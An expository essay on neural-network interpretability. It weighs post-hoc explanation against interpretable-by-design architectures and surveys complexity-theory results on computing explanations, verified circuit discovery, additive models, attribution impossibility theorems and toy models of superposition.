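# Model complexity as an obstacle to interpretability, and the case for architectures that reduce it

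## Why deep models are hard to explain, and two ways to respond

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies how a model arrives at its outputs and how well people can understand the process. A *model* here is a function that a computer has fitted to data. It might take the pixels of a picture and output the label "cat", or take a passage of text and predict the next word. The most capable models are deep neural networks. Their developers can look up every number inside them and still not know why a given input leads to a given output.

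Researchers have responded in two ways. Some use *post-hoc analysis*, which explains a model after training. Others make models *interpretable by design*, building or training them so that the parts a person reads are the parts that compute the output. Many researchers favour interpretable design because they think deep networks are too complex for post-hoc analysis to be reliable. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "complex" means.

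### The parts of a network

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. A *neuron* is a unit in a hidden layer, which sits between the input and the output. It multiplies each incoming number by a *weight* (the strength of that connection), adds up the results and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. The result is the neuron's *activation*. Training adjusts the weights whenever the network makes mistakes on its training data, so no programmer decides what any particular neuron does. In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) attributes the opacity of deep networks to the combination of their size and their training. They link simple calculations through as many as hundreds of billions of connections, and no programmer wrote those connections.

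Ordinary models are *dense*, meaning that nearly all their weights are nonzero. A *weight-sparse model* is trained so that nearly all its weights are zero. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes models with as few as one nonzero weight in a thousand.

Most language models are *transformers*. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and sends the lists through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. The attention layer computes how much each token should draw on the tokens before it and copies information between them accordingly. The MLP layer contains the neurons and works on each token separately. Both layers add their results to a running total called the *residual stream*, which later layers take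 as input.

The residual stream has far fewer dimensions (entries in the list) than there are neurons communicating through it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway up a 50-layer transformer, the 25 MLP layers below, which write to the stream, therefore have 100 times as many neurons as it has dimensions, and so do the 25 above, which read from it.

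A network would be easier to explain if each neuron matched a single *feature*, which is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "inside a quoted string". Some neurons do, such as the curve detectors in image classifiers. Others are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names.

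The usual explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions, where a direction is a pattern of activation across many neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives a small example with two neurons and three colours, each represented by an arrow 120 degrees from the next, so the first neuron's activation changes for all three colours even though nothing went wrong in training. Superposition works when few features are active at once. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced it in small artificial networks and wrote that neurons in large language models seemed rarely to match a clean feature. Studies from 2026 have made that last point an open question again.

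A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features out of a very large set, in the hope of undoing superposition. A *circuit* is a small set of units and connections in a network that carries out one behaviour; *Zoom In* (2020) introduced the idea that circuits contain meaningful algorithms. *Ablation* means switching off part of a network, by setting it to zero or to its average, to see what depends on it. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes, and it can be very low even when the explanation fully satisfies its reader.

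### Four things called complexity

Deep networks are opaque even to the experts who made them, so the problem here is not that a company keeps a model secret or that a user lacks the training to read it. Researchers who blame "complexity" for this opacity mean at least four different things by the word.

One is the sheer *number of parts*. Another is *nonlinear interaction* between them. In an additive model the output is a sum of separate curves, one for each input:

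y = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

When a model's inputs don't interact, anyone can plot a curve for each input and read off what it contributes. Once inputs interact, the formula needs further terms for pairs, triples and so on. Twenty inputs make 190 pairs and over a million possible combinations of all sizes. In *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026) attribute the poor interpretability of deep networks to dense connections, which draw many features into high-order interactions that are hard to separate.

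The third is the *mismatch between parts and human concepts*. Neurons may not correspond to features, as superposition predicts, and the features may not correspond to anything people have a word for. Fleisher warns that even an analyst who knew what every unit tracked might find those properties inscrutable or gerrymandered. A design that gives each feature its own neuron would fix the mismatch between neurons and features, but the features might still not match human concepts.

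The last is the *length of the shortest accurate explanation*. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) measures it by Kolmogorov complexity, K(f), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the same function f as the model. No general procedure can calculate K(f), but the definition is useful because it depends only on the function, not on how the network implements it. For example, an enormous network that has learned only to add two numbers has a small K(f).

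A model can be complex in one of these four senses and simple in another. A linear model with 10,000 inputs has many parts but no interaction between them. The parity function, which reports whether an even number of its inputs are switched on, fits in one line of code, yet its output depends on every input at once, and knowing all but one of them doesn't help predict it. Changing the architecture can reduce only some of these kinds of complexity. Setting weights to zero removes connections and may make neurons correspond more closely to concepts, but two models that compute the same function have the same K(f), whatever their architecture, so a designer can lower K(f) only by accepting a model that behaves differently.

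### Three senses of transparency

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) criticized papers for calling their models interpretable without saying what they meant, and distinguished three senses in which a model might be transparent. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still classifies models by these senses, and limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them transparent in the first sense.

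That first sense is *simulatability*, which means that a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation up to the output. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is vague, but human patience varies by a few orders of magnitude at most, and nobody has enough to work through a network with billions of weights. Supposedly simple models can also have too many parts to simulate. Lipton argues that a deep decision tree, an unwieldy list of rules or a linear model with very many inputs can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Where K(f) is also large, the failure is permanent, because no rewriting of the model will make it short enough for a person to step through.

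*Decomposability* is a weaker requirement that every input, parameter and calculation have an intuitive meaning. The mismatch with human concepts can prevent this, since a polysemantic neuron has no single meaning. Interaction can also prevent it, less obviously, by making the meaning of one part depend on others. In Lipton's example of an ordinary linear model, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or weak immunity. For large models, decomposability is the sense of interpretability worth pursuing because it lets people reason about a model without holding all of it in their heads, as Elhage and colleagues explain in *Toy Models of Superposition*.

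The third sense, *algorithmic transparency*, concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, training provably converges to a unique solution. Nobody has a comparable guarantee for deep networks because their weights interact nonlinearly. The number of weights is not the obstacle, since the guarantee still holds for a linear model with a million weights. Simpler architectures offer little help here, because training a weight-sparse transformer involves much the same trial-and-error optimisation as training a dense one.

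### Explaining afterwards and building differently

Some post-hoc methods fit a small, readable model to the behaviour of the large one. LIME, for instance, approximates the large model near a single input with a linear model, and uses that to report which features of the input mattered most for the decision. Other methods look for a *sufficient reason*, a set of input values that fixes the model's output whatever the other values are. For example, if a lending model refuses everyone with two past defaults, those two defaults are a sufficient reason for a refusal. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and circuit-finding examine the network's internal computations. None of these methods reduces the model's predictive performance, a practical advantage that Lipton notes.

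Models that are interpretable by design include small decision trees, additive models, and neural networks with some constraint on their structure. One such constraint is a *concept bottleneck*, a layer of human-readable concepts that every prediction must pass through. A bird classifier of this type would first estimate whether the bird has features such as a "hooked beak" or "webbed feet", then predict the species from those estimates alone.

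Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, give a workable test for distinguishing the two approaches. A method is interpretable by design if its readable parts belong to the computation that produces the output, so that modifying them directly changes the output. A concept bottleneck meets this test, but an SAE in its usual role does not, because it produces an approximate copy of activations that the model computes without it.

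In practice, the two approaches overlap. Some designers add a side channel that lets information bypass the named concepts, which recovers accuracy but gives up some of the guarantee. Weight-sparse models still need analysis after training, because someone has to find their circuits and work out what they do. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) presents such models as a complement to the post-hoc analysis of dense networks. It seems better to think of design as a way to make later analysis easier than as a way to avoid it.

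### The argument for simpler architectures

The case for building models differently has four premises.

1. Deep models are complex in the senses set out above.
2. This complexity makes post-hoc explanations unfaithful, partial or unaffordable.
3. Architecture can reduce the complexity.
4. The *capability cost*, meaning the accuracy, data or compute given up to make a model easier to interpret, is acceptable.

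Nobody disputes the first premise's claim about the number of parts, but whether those parts fail to match human concepts is still an open question. The relevant evidence comes from studies of small networks that researchers can understand completely and of individual neurons in standard networks. If ordinary neurons turn out to be fairly easy to interpret, much of the argument loses its basis.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, is the best-known defender of the second premise. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018, usually cited by its 2019 journal date), she poses a dilemma for "explanations", by which she means second models that imitate the original ones. If an explanation disagrees with the original model on some inputs, it is wrong there, and a user who cannot tell which inputs those are has reason to distrust it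 everywhere. With 90% agreement, one explanation in ten is false. If the two always agree, the explanation does the original's job, and "one would not need the original model in the first place".

Even an explanatory model that closely matched the original's predictions would not satisfy her, because it could reach them in a different way. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that their model relied on race, and accused COMPAS of doing the same. But race correlates with age and criminal history, and COMPAS may have used only those two factors.

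Rao states a formal version of the dilemma. If an explanation g is simpler than the model f by more than a fixed constant, so that K(g) < K(f) − c, then the two differ on at least one input. If they agreed everywhere, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so K(f) could not exceed K(g) by more than c. The theorem is correct, but it guarantees only one disagreement, possibly on an input that nobody will ever enter. Rao also shows that an explanation confined to one region of inputs can be much simpler than one that covers them all. The theorem also leaves a gap in the second half of the dilemma. A trained network may be a needlessly long description of a simple function. If an analyst recovers the short version, it makes sense to discard the network, but post-hoc analysis was needed to find that version.

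Fleisher answers the first half by arguing that scientists learn from models they know to be partly false, and that an explanation that simplifies a network can give real understanding in the same way. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, develops the comparison with the ideal gas law, which assumes that particles never interact. Their interactions hardly affect the result at low pressure and high temperature, and physicists know to switch to another law when the pressure rises. Sullivan finds that the leading explanation methods often fail to meet this standard. She also cites tests in which the best feature-importance method only approached 85% agreement with the model it was explaining, which suggests that Rudin's figure of 90% may be generous. A partial explanation can therefore be useful, provided its user knows where it stops holding, but users of many current methods don't know this.

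The dilemma also applies less to methods that do not imitate the network. A circuit consists of the network's own parts, so the fair criticism is that it covers only one of thousands of behaviours. SAEs fall somewhere in between, because they reconstruct the activations with some error.

Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that a faithful explanation describes the model and leaves open whether the world works the same way. This limit applies to both approaches, even when the explanation is perfectly faithful. Lipton describes a model of pneumonia deaths that rated patients with asthma as lower risk because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. A faithful explanation would report that rule correctly, but a doctor who took it for a fact about asthma would send the wrong patients home.

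Three kinds of evidence bear on premise 2. Proofs about computing time address whether explanations can be produced fast enough to use. Attempts to reverse-engineer trained language models show how partial or unfaithful explanations are in practice. Experiments with people test whether explanations help them predict or correct a model.

Testing premise 3 requires training a model with simpler structure and an ordinary one to the same level of performance, then comparing how easy they are to analyze. Experiments with people also matter, because a structure can be simple without being easier for people to understand. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) cites early findings of that kind against Rudin. It also raises the objection that a simpler design cannot be retrofitted to systems already in use, which no experiment will change.

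Whether premise 4 holds depends on measured accuracy and compute, and the answer may well differ between models of tabular medical records and language models. Rudin says there is usually no loss of accuracy on structured data with meaningful variables. She claims much less about language models. In AIhub's interview *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), she accepted black boxes where mistakes matter little or where a person can correct the output afterwards. She also said that researchers "currently have no idea" how to make large language models interpretable, because they do not yet know what interpretability would mean for these models.

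## Mathematical results on how hard explanations are to compute

Premise 2 of the argument for simpler architectures includes the claim that post-hoc explanations of complex models can take too much computation to be practical. Theorists can test part of this claim without training any models. They define exactly what counts as an explanation, then analyze how fast the time needed to find one grows with the size of the model.

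Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, applied this method to three classes of model. They define one class as more interpretable than another, with respect to a particular question, if answering that question is a strictly easier kind of problem for the first class. They wanted to see whether this definition agrees with the common belief that decision trees and linear models are easier to explain than neural networks, and it mostly does. They don't present it as the right definition of interpretability.

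### Three questions about one prediction

The models in the paper take n inputs, each 0 or 1, and output 0 or 1. For a single prediction, the paper asks:

- *Minimum change*: what is the smallest number of inputs that must flip for the output to flip?
- *Minimum sufficient reason*: what is the smallest set of inputs whose present values are enough to fix the output?
- *Counting completions*: if some inputs stay fixed and the rest vary freely, how many of the resulting combinations (completions) give the output 1? When the present output is 1, this is the number of completions that keep it.

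A function of three inputs is enough to show how these work:

(x₁ AND x₂) OR NOT x₃

*The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019) draws this same function as a small neural network. At the input (1, 1, 0), the network outputs 1 because x₁ and x₂ are both on and because x₃ is off, and either condition would be enough. Flipping any single input leaves the output at 1, but flipping x₁ and x₃ together changes it, so the minimum change is 2. If x₁ stays at 1 and the other two inputs vary, three of the four combinations give 1.

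To find the smallest sufficient reason, start with the smallest sets and look for a completion that breaks each one.

| Inputs held fixed | Completion that gives 0 | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0, 1) | no |
| x₁ = 1 | (1, 0, 1) | no |
| x₂ = 1 | (0, 1, 1) | no |
| x₃ = 0 | none exists | yes |

The smallest sufficient reason is x₃ = 0. The pair x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 is also a sufficient reason, and neither half of it is sufficient alone. A common faster method starts with all the inputs and discards them one at a time for as long as the rest remain sufficient. If it discards x₃ first, it returns the pair instead of the shorter reason.

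Three inputs have 8 subsets, and twenty have 1,048,576. Checking them all for twenty inputs, by trying every completion of each subset, takes 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, runs of the model, which a computer can manage if the model is small. A hundred inputs have more than 10³⁰ subsets, too many for any computer to check one by one. The theorems concern whether a cleverer method could avoid this growth.

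### Trees, linear models and networks

The paper covers three classes of model. Free binary decision diagrams are flowcharts of yes-or-no tests that never test the same input twice on one path, and they include decision trees as a special case. Perceptrons are linear models that output 1 when a weighted sum of their inputs reaches a threshold. Multilayer perceptrons are ordinary neural networks.

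Complexity theory sorts problems into classes. *P* contains those that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. *NP* contains those where a "yes" answer has a proof that can be checked in polynomial time. Minimum change is an example, because running the model on the altered input shows that the output flips. *coNP* contains those where a "no" answer has such a proof. Checking whether a set is a sufficient reason is an example, because one completion that changes the output proves that it is not. *Σ₂ᵖ* (pronounced "sigma-two-p") contains questions of the form "is there a set such that every completion keeps the output?", where even checking a proposed set may be hard. *#P* ("sharp-P") contains the counting versions of NP problems. A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is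 as hard as anything in it.

| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | P | P | NP-complete |
| Check a given sufficient reason | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Count completions | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The first three questions are easy to answer for perceptrons because each input raises or lowers the sum by a fixed amount. An algorithm can sort the inputs by how strongly they support the current output and work down the list. Sorting fails for a network because the effect of one input depends on the others. Networks can also imitate any logical formula, since a neuron that computes max(0, 1 − x) acts as NOT and one that computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) acts as AND. Hard questions about formulas therefore become hard questions about networks. Of the four kinds of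 complexity distinguished earlier, this suggests that interaction is the cause rather than the number of parts, since a minimum sufficient reason is still easy to find for a perceptron with a million inputs.

Two entries in the table don't fit the usual ranking. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for a decision tree, the standard example of a transparent model. Counting completions exactly is as hard for a perceptron as for a network. An efficient algorithm can approximate the count for perceptrons, but under standard assumptions no such algorithm exists for networks.

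Tolerating rare exceptions does not make the search easier. Wäldchen and colleagues studied sets of inputs that preserve the output with at least a given probability when the other inputs are random. In the example above, holding x₁ at 1 preserves the output with probability 0.75. Finding the smallest such set is complete for the class NP^PP, which combines a search over sets with a counting problem for each candidate. Random sampling handles the counting well enough, but the search remains hard. They proved that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set whose size is within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest, where d is the number of inputs and α is any positive number. With 10,000 inputs and α = 0.5, that factor is 100. Returning every input already guarantees a factor of d, so the theorem rules out guarantees that improve much on this trivial method.

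The classes in the table cannot separate shallow networks from deep ones, because the problems become hard after a small, fixed number of layers. To compare depths, Barceló and colleagues used *parameterized complexity*, which tracks how running time depends on a number k, usually small, as well as on the problem's size. Here k is the number of inputs that may change. For some problems, a larger k multiplies the running time but does not raise the exponent on the problem's size, so large cases stay manageable while k is small. For others, such as finding k people in a social network who all know one another (a *clique*), researchers believe that no algorithm achieves this. These harder problems are sorted into a hierarchy of classes, and the paper uses a version called the W(Maj) hierarchy. If every class in it is strictly harder than the one below, then finding the minimum change is strictly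 harder for networks with 9t + 27 layers than for networks with 3t + 3, for every whole number t ≥ 1. The smallest case compares 36 layers with 6, so the theorem does not show that the problem is harder for 12 layers than for 6. It also covers only networks whose weights have few digits.

### What hardness means since October 2026

Most of these results assume that P ≠ NP. If P = NP, every yes-or-no question in the table has a polynomial-time algorithm. The gap between trees and networks for the minimum sufficient reason needs the stronger assumption that Σ₂ᵖ is larger than NP.

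Whether P equals NP is still an open question. In the blog post *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026), computer scientist Bill Gasarch gives two reasons for believing that P and NP differ. The first is that many people have looked for a polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-complete problem and failed. The second, which he finds more convincing, is that one such algorithm would make every problem in NP solvable in polynomial time.

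P ≠ NP says only that these problems take more than polynomial time. To conclude that they take exponential time, researchers relied on the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH). It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of conditions, each of which mentions three variables. The hypothesis was that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for n variables, for some fixed c above zero. In October 2026, OpenAI and its rival Anthropic each proved it false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm, leaving aside a polynomial factor, as

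2^O(n · log log n / √(log n))

The algorithm in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) is faster than exponential, because the exponent grows more slowly than n, but it is still far slower than polynomial. It also counts the satisfying assignments, so the usual reason for taking #P-hardness to mean exponential time no longer holds either. Both results have machine-checked proofs in Lean, and Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reports that a simpler refutation of the exponential time hypothesis appeared within a month.

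NP-hardness by itself therefore no longer suggests exponential running time. The theorems of Barceló and colleagues and of Wäldchen and colleagues do not depend on ETH, so they still hold. But the refutation of ETH somewhat weakens the confidence in P ≠ NP behind them, because Gasarch's first reason for believing P ≠ NP, a long record of failed attempts, also applied to ETH.

The new 3-SAT algorithm probably makes no practical difference to anyone trying to explain a network. Its saving grows extremely slowly with the number of variables. At a million variables, log log n / √(log n) is still about 0.97 (with logarithms to base 2), before counting the constant hidden by the O notation. An analyst would also have to translate the network into a 3-SAT formula, adding variables for the calculations inside its neurons. A network with 20 binary inputs and a million weights could become a formula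 with millions of variables, and trying all 1,048,576 possible inputs would be much quicker than solving it. Computational Complexity describes the same obstacle for the travelling salesman problem, where translation adds so many variables that the new algorithm gains nothing.

The failure of ETH weakens some parameterized results more than others. ETH implied that finding a clique of size k takes roughly n^k steps, so trying every group of k was close to the best possible method. That lower bound may still be true, but it no longer has a proof, and it no longer counts as evidence that the lowest level of the ordinary hierarchy is hard. The depth theorem rests on a different assumption, that the levels of the W(Maj) hierarchy are distinct, which the failure of ETH doesn't contradict. The 36-against-6 comparison needs the eleventh level of W(Maj) to be harder than the tenth, which the clique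 bound never addressed. The theorem remains valid, but its premise is unproved and rather specialized.

### Finding circuits with guarantees

The questions so far treat the model as a function from inputs to outputs. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) applied the same kind of analysis to circuits. Encouragingly, they proved that an algorithm can find what they call a *quasi-minimal* circuit with very few checks. Such a circuit is faithful and contains at least one part whose removal would make it unfaithful. To find one, put the network's parts in any order and consider the circuits formed by adding them one by one. The empty circuit is unfaithful and the whole network is faithful, so adding some part must turn an unfaithful circuit into a faithful one. Repeatedly halving the search range finds such a part in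 about 10 checks for 1,000 parts, or 20 for a million.

The guarantee is weak, because a quasi-minimal circuit may contain any number of useless parts. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) sets out stronger requirements and shows how they can mislead. Suppose a circuit combines three parts by exclusive-or (which outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1), and the parts carry the signals x₂, x₁ and x₁. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the circuit outputs x₂. Removing any one part changes the output, so the circuit looks as small as possible, but removing both copies of x₁ together leaves the output unchanged.

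Each check of faithfulness can also take a lot of computation. Researchers usually run the circuit and the full network on a sample of inputs and compare the outputs. Hadad and colleagues instead used a *verifier*, a program that tries to prove that a network meets a stated condition for every input in a region. They joined the network to a copy of the circuit, fed both the same input, and used the verifier to try to prove that their outputs never differed by more than a set tolerance. Starting from the full network, their algorithm removed parts one at a time as long as the proof still succeeded.

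Hadad and colleagues tried this on small image classifiers. Circuits found by sampling stayed faithful throughout the region around their inputs in only 46.5% of cases on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and in 9.5% on TaxiNet, another image dataset. The verified circuits were faithful in every case and only slightly larger, averaging 19 image filters on CIFAR-10 compared with 16. Verification took an average of 3 minutes per circuit on TaxiNet and 50 on CIFAR-10, while sampling averaged less than a second. The networks were tiny by current standards, and the researchers acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models.

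The low scores for sampling matter as much as the perfect scores for verification, because they show that a circuit can match its network on every input a researcher tries and still differ from it on inputs very close to those. This is more direct evidence for premise 2 than any hardness theorem, because it comes from trained networks.

### Additive models are only sometimes easy

Additive models keep their inputs separate, which removes the interactions that may make networks hard to explain. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that whether this makes them easy to explain depends on the question, the range of values that inputs can take, and what computes each input's curve. The table compares ordinary networks with *neural additive models*, which use a separate small network to compute each curve. All the models are classifiers, except in the last row.

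| Question | Ordinary network | Additive, few values per input | Additive, continuous inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | NP-complete | P | NP-complete |
| Check a given sufficient reason | coNP-complete | P | coNP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | P | coNP-hard |
| Is an input irrelevant everywhere? | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Count completions | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |
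| Shapley values (numerical output) | #P-complete | P | #P-complete |

The first three rows of the middle column show the benefit that advocates of simple architectures expect. When each input has only a few possible values, an algorithm can try them all, find how far each curve could push the total towards the other outcome, and sort the inputs as it would for a perceptron. With continuous inputs, it must find the lowest point of each curve, which is hard when a neural network computes the curve. The additive structure then helps only with the minimum sufficient reason, which moves to an easier complexity class but is still hard to compute. Models whose curves are splines (smooth joined-up polynomials) avoid this problem because the algorithm can find the lowest points with simple algebra.

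The last row concerns *Shapley values*, which give each input a share of the credit for an output by averaging its contribution over all the orders in which the inputs could become known. For an additive model that outputs a number, each input's average can be computed separately. If the same model outputs a decision by comparing that number with a threshold, this is no longer possible and the problem becomes #P-complete, even when each input can take only a few values. A lender could therefore compute exact Shapley values for a credit score quickly, but would have no comparably fast method for the approval decision based on that score.

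These theorems are about worst cases, and Bassan and colleagues point out two ways to avoid them. Dividing continuous inputs into bins moves a model from the right-hand column to the middle one. If each input has few possible values, rounding the model's coefficients to low precision also makes counting completions manageable. Either step makes the model coarser, which accounts for some of the gain.

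*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) presents an efficient method for the continuous case. It looks for the smallest set of inputs that, when held fixed, keeps the output the same under limited changes to the others. First, a verifier narrows down how far each single-input network could push the total towards the opposite decision, until the inputs can be ranked. A binary search then finds the smallest number of top-ranked inputs that must be held fixed. For n inputs, this second stage needs about log₂ n checks of the whole model, whereas an exhaustive search may need 2ⁿ. Every check is still NP-hard in the worst case, but the first stage applies the verifier only to the single-input networks.

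On a breast cancer dataset, the method found explanations averaging 4 inputs in 36 seconds. The usual method, which discards inputs one at a time and guarantees less, took about 635 seconds and left more than 16 inputs. On home-loan applications, the new explanations were again the shortest, with 5.6 inputs against 9.5 for the better of two older variants, but they took 318 seconds to find, against 250. The researchers also tried replacing the verifier with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. This took under 10 seconds, but only 31% of the resulting explanations on one credit dataset and 25% on the home-loan data were sufficient. Plotting an additive model's curves from samples, the usual way to read these models, can therefore mislead people if the plot misses a narrow dip.

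Even for a decision tree, a sufficient reason must hold for every combination of the remaining inputs, including unrealistic ones. If a tree distinguishes pictures of 0 from pictures of 1, an explanation may fail only because some meaningless pattern of pixels would change the answer. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) studies explanations that need to hold only for realistic inputs, as judged by a second model, and proves that the difficulty then depends mainly on that second model. An algorithm can find an irreducible sufficient reason for a plain tree in polynomial time, but the task becomes NP-hard when the second model is a neural network, so a simple architecture keeps its advantage only where the realistic inputs are also simple to describe.

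### Scores that leave out what users want to know

Some explanations are fast to compute but don't answer the user's question about the model. Attribution methods give each input feature a score for its contribution to an output. A method is *complete* if the scores add up to the difference between the output and the model's average output, and *linear* if each feature's score for the sum of two models equals the sum of its scores for the two models. Shapley values have both properties. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proved that scores from complete and linear methods may carry no information about how the model behaves near the input being explained.

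A model with one input, ranging from 0 to 1, shows why. Completeness requires the score for the input at 0.5 to equal the output there minus the average output. Suppose two models both output 1 at 0.5. The first rises from there and the second falls, but they bend elsewhere so that both average 0.4. Both get a score of 0.6, so the score doesn't show whether raising the input would raise the output. The theorem extends this to many inputs. If the class of models is flexible enough, it includes a model for every combination of score and local behaviour, and a test that relies on the scores alone does no better than random guessing.

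This theorem needs no assumption about P and NP, so faster computers or algorithms would not help. It applies only to flexible models, which excludes linear models because their slope is the same everywhere. It does apply to additive models with flexible curves, as the one-input example shows, but their users can look at the curve instead of the score. This advantage of readable structure is unrelated to computing time. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result, in which one group of correlated inputs is enough to make attribution to single inputs fail even for very simple functions. It proposes scoring groups of inputs instead.

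### Looking for the simplest faithful description

In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) treat interpretation as data compression and prefer the shortest explanation that is faithful to within a chosen tolerance. The explanation must be faithful to the parts as well as the whole, with enough detail for someone to rebuild an approximation of every component it covers. "This layer computes some mathematical function" is true but doesn't meet that standard. By Rao's theorem, an explanation that matches the model perfectly can't be shorter than K(f), the length of the shortest exact program, but one that allows small errors can be.

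In this scheme, the length of an explanation is the combined length of two parts. The first describes the components and how they connect, and a computer can estimate its length. The second relates each component to ideas that people already have. Rewriting a model in a simpler form improves the explanation only if it shortens the first part by at least as much as it lengthens the second. For example, replacing a thousand plain components with ten strange ones might make the description shorter but harder to understand.

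This makes the hope behind simpler architectures precise, but the proposal includes no experiments and no bound on how long the search would take. Gauderis and colleagues cite a theorem that every efficiently computable function breaks down into a manageable number of small pieces. The theorem guarantees that a decomposition exists, but not that anyone can find it in a trained network. Their argument also depends on shorter descriptions being easier for people to understand, which they state as an assumption.

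### From worst cases to trained networks

If an explanation problem is NP-hard, no polynomial-time method solves it for every network unless P = NP. NP-hardness doesn't establish how common the difficult networks are. The proofs construct such networks by encoding a known hard problem in the weights, and training may rarely produce anything like them. Barceló and colleagues list this focus on the worst case among the limits of their work.

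Experience with other NP-complete problems gives some reason for optimism. To search for the smallest circuits, Hadad and colleagues had to solve the minimum hitting set problem, which is NP-complete but which existing software often solves quickly. The solutions gave a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit. Some circuits found by the simple one-at-a-time method matched this bound, which proves that they were the smallest. Researchers have therefore found the smallest circuits in a few small trained networks, although doing so is intractable in general.

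Scale would still be a reason for pessimism even if P = NP, because a polynomial-time method can still be far too slow on a network as large as a language model. Finding one verified circuit in the small CIFAR-10 network took about 50 minutes on average, and a language model has many orders of magnitude more weights.

Comparisons between classes of model can also make the simple ones seem easier to explain than they are, because running time is measured relative to the size of the model. The parity function, which tests whether an even number of inputs are on, is an extreme case. A small network can compute it for 20 inputs, but a decision tree must test every input on every path, so it needs 1,048,576 leaves. Answering a question about the tree can therefore take a lot of computation even if the time is polynomial in the tree's size.

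An explanation can be quick to compute and still be too long for anyone to take in. The smallest sufficient reason for a perceptron with 10,000 inputs takes little time to find, but it may contain thousands of inputs if the weights are all about equal.

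## Experiments on small networks that can be understood completely

Researchers study trained networks under controlled conditions by building very small ones and generating the training data themselves. Because they know every feature in the data, they can check whether an explanation of the network is correct. They can't do this for a language model, because nobody has a list of its features.

### Storing many features in few dimensions

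The best-known example is the toy model that Elhage and colleagues built to study superposition. Its input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. Each number is 0 with probability S (the *sparsity*) and otherwise falls at random between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

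The matrix W has one column for each feature. Column Wᵢ is the direction that stands for feature i in the m-dimensional space. The network uses the same directions to read the features back, so feature j leaks into output i in proportion to the overlap Wᵢ·Wⱼ. The bias b adds a constant to each output, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Training minimizes the squared error, weighted by the importance Iᵢ of each feature:

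L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Without the ReLU, the network is linear and its loss behaves like the sum of two terms:

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The first term falls as the network stores more features at full length. The second term, *interference*, grows whenever two feature directions overlap. In a linear network, interference always outweighs the benefit of storing more than m features.

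ReLU reduces the harm caused by overlap between features. If feature j is active alone and its overlap with feature i is negative, output i would be below 0 without ReLU, which sets it to the correct value of 0. Most of the remaining harm comes from features that are active together, which seldom happens when features are rare. Two independent features coincide in a quarter of inputs if each is active half the time, but in only one input in 10,000 if each is active 1% of the time.

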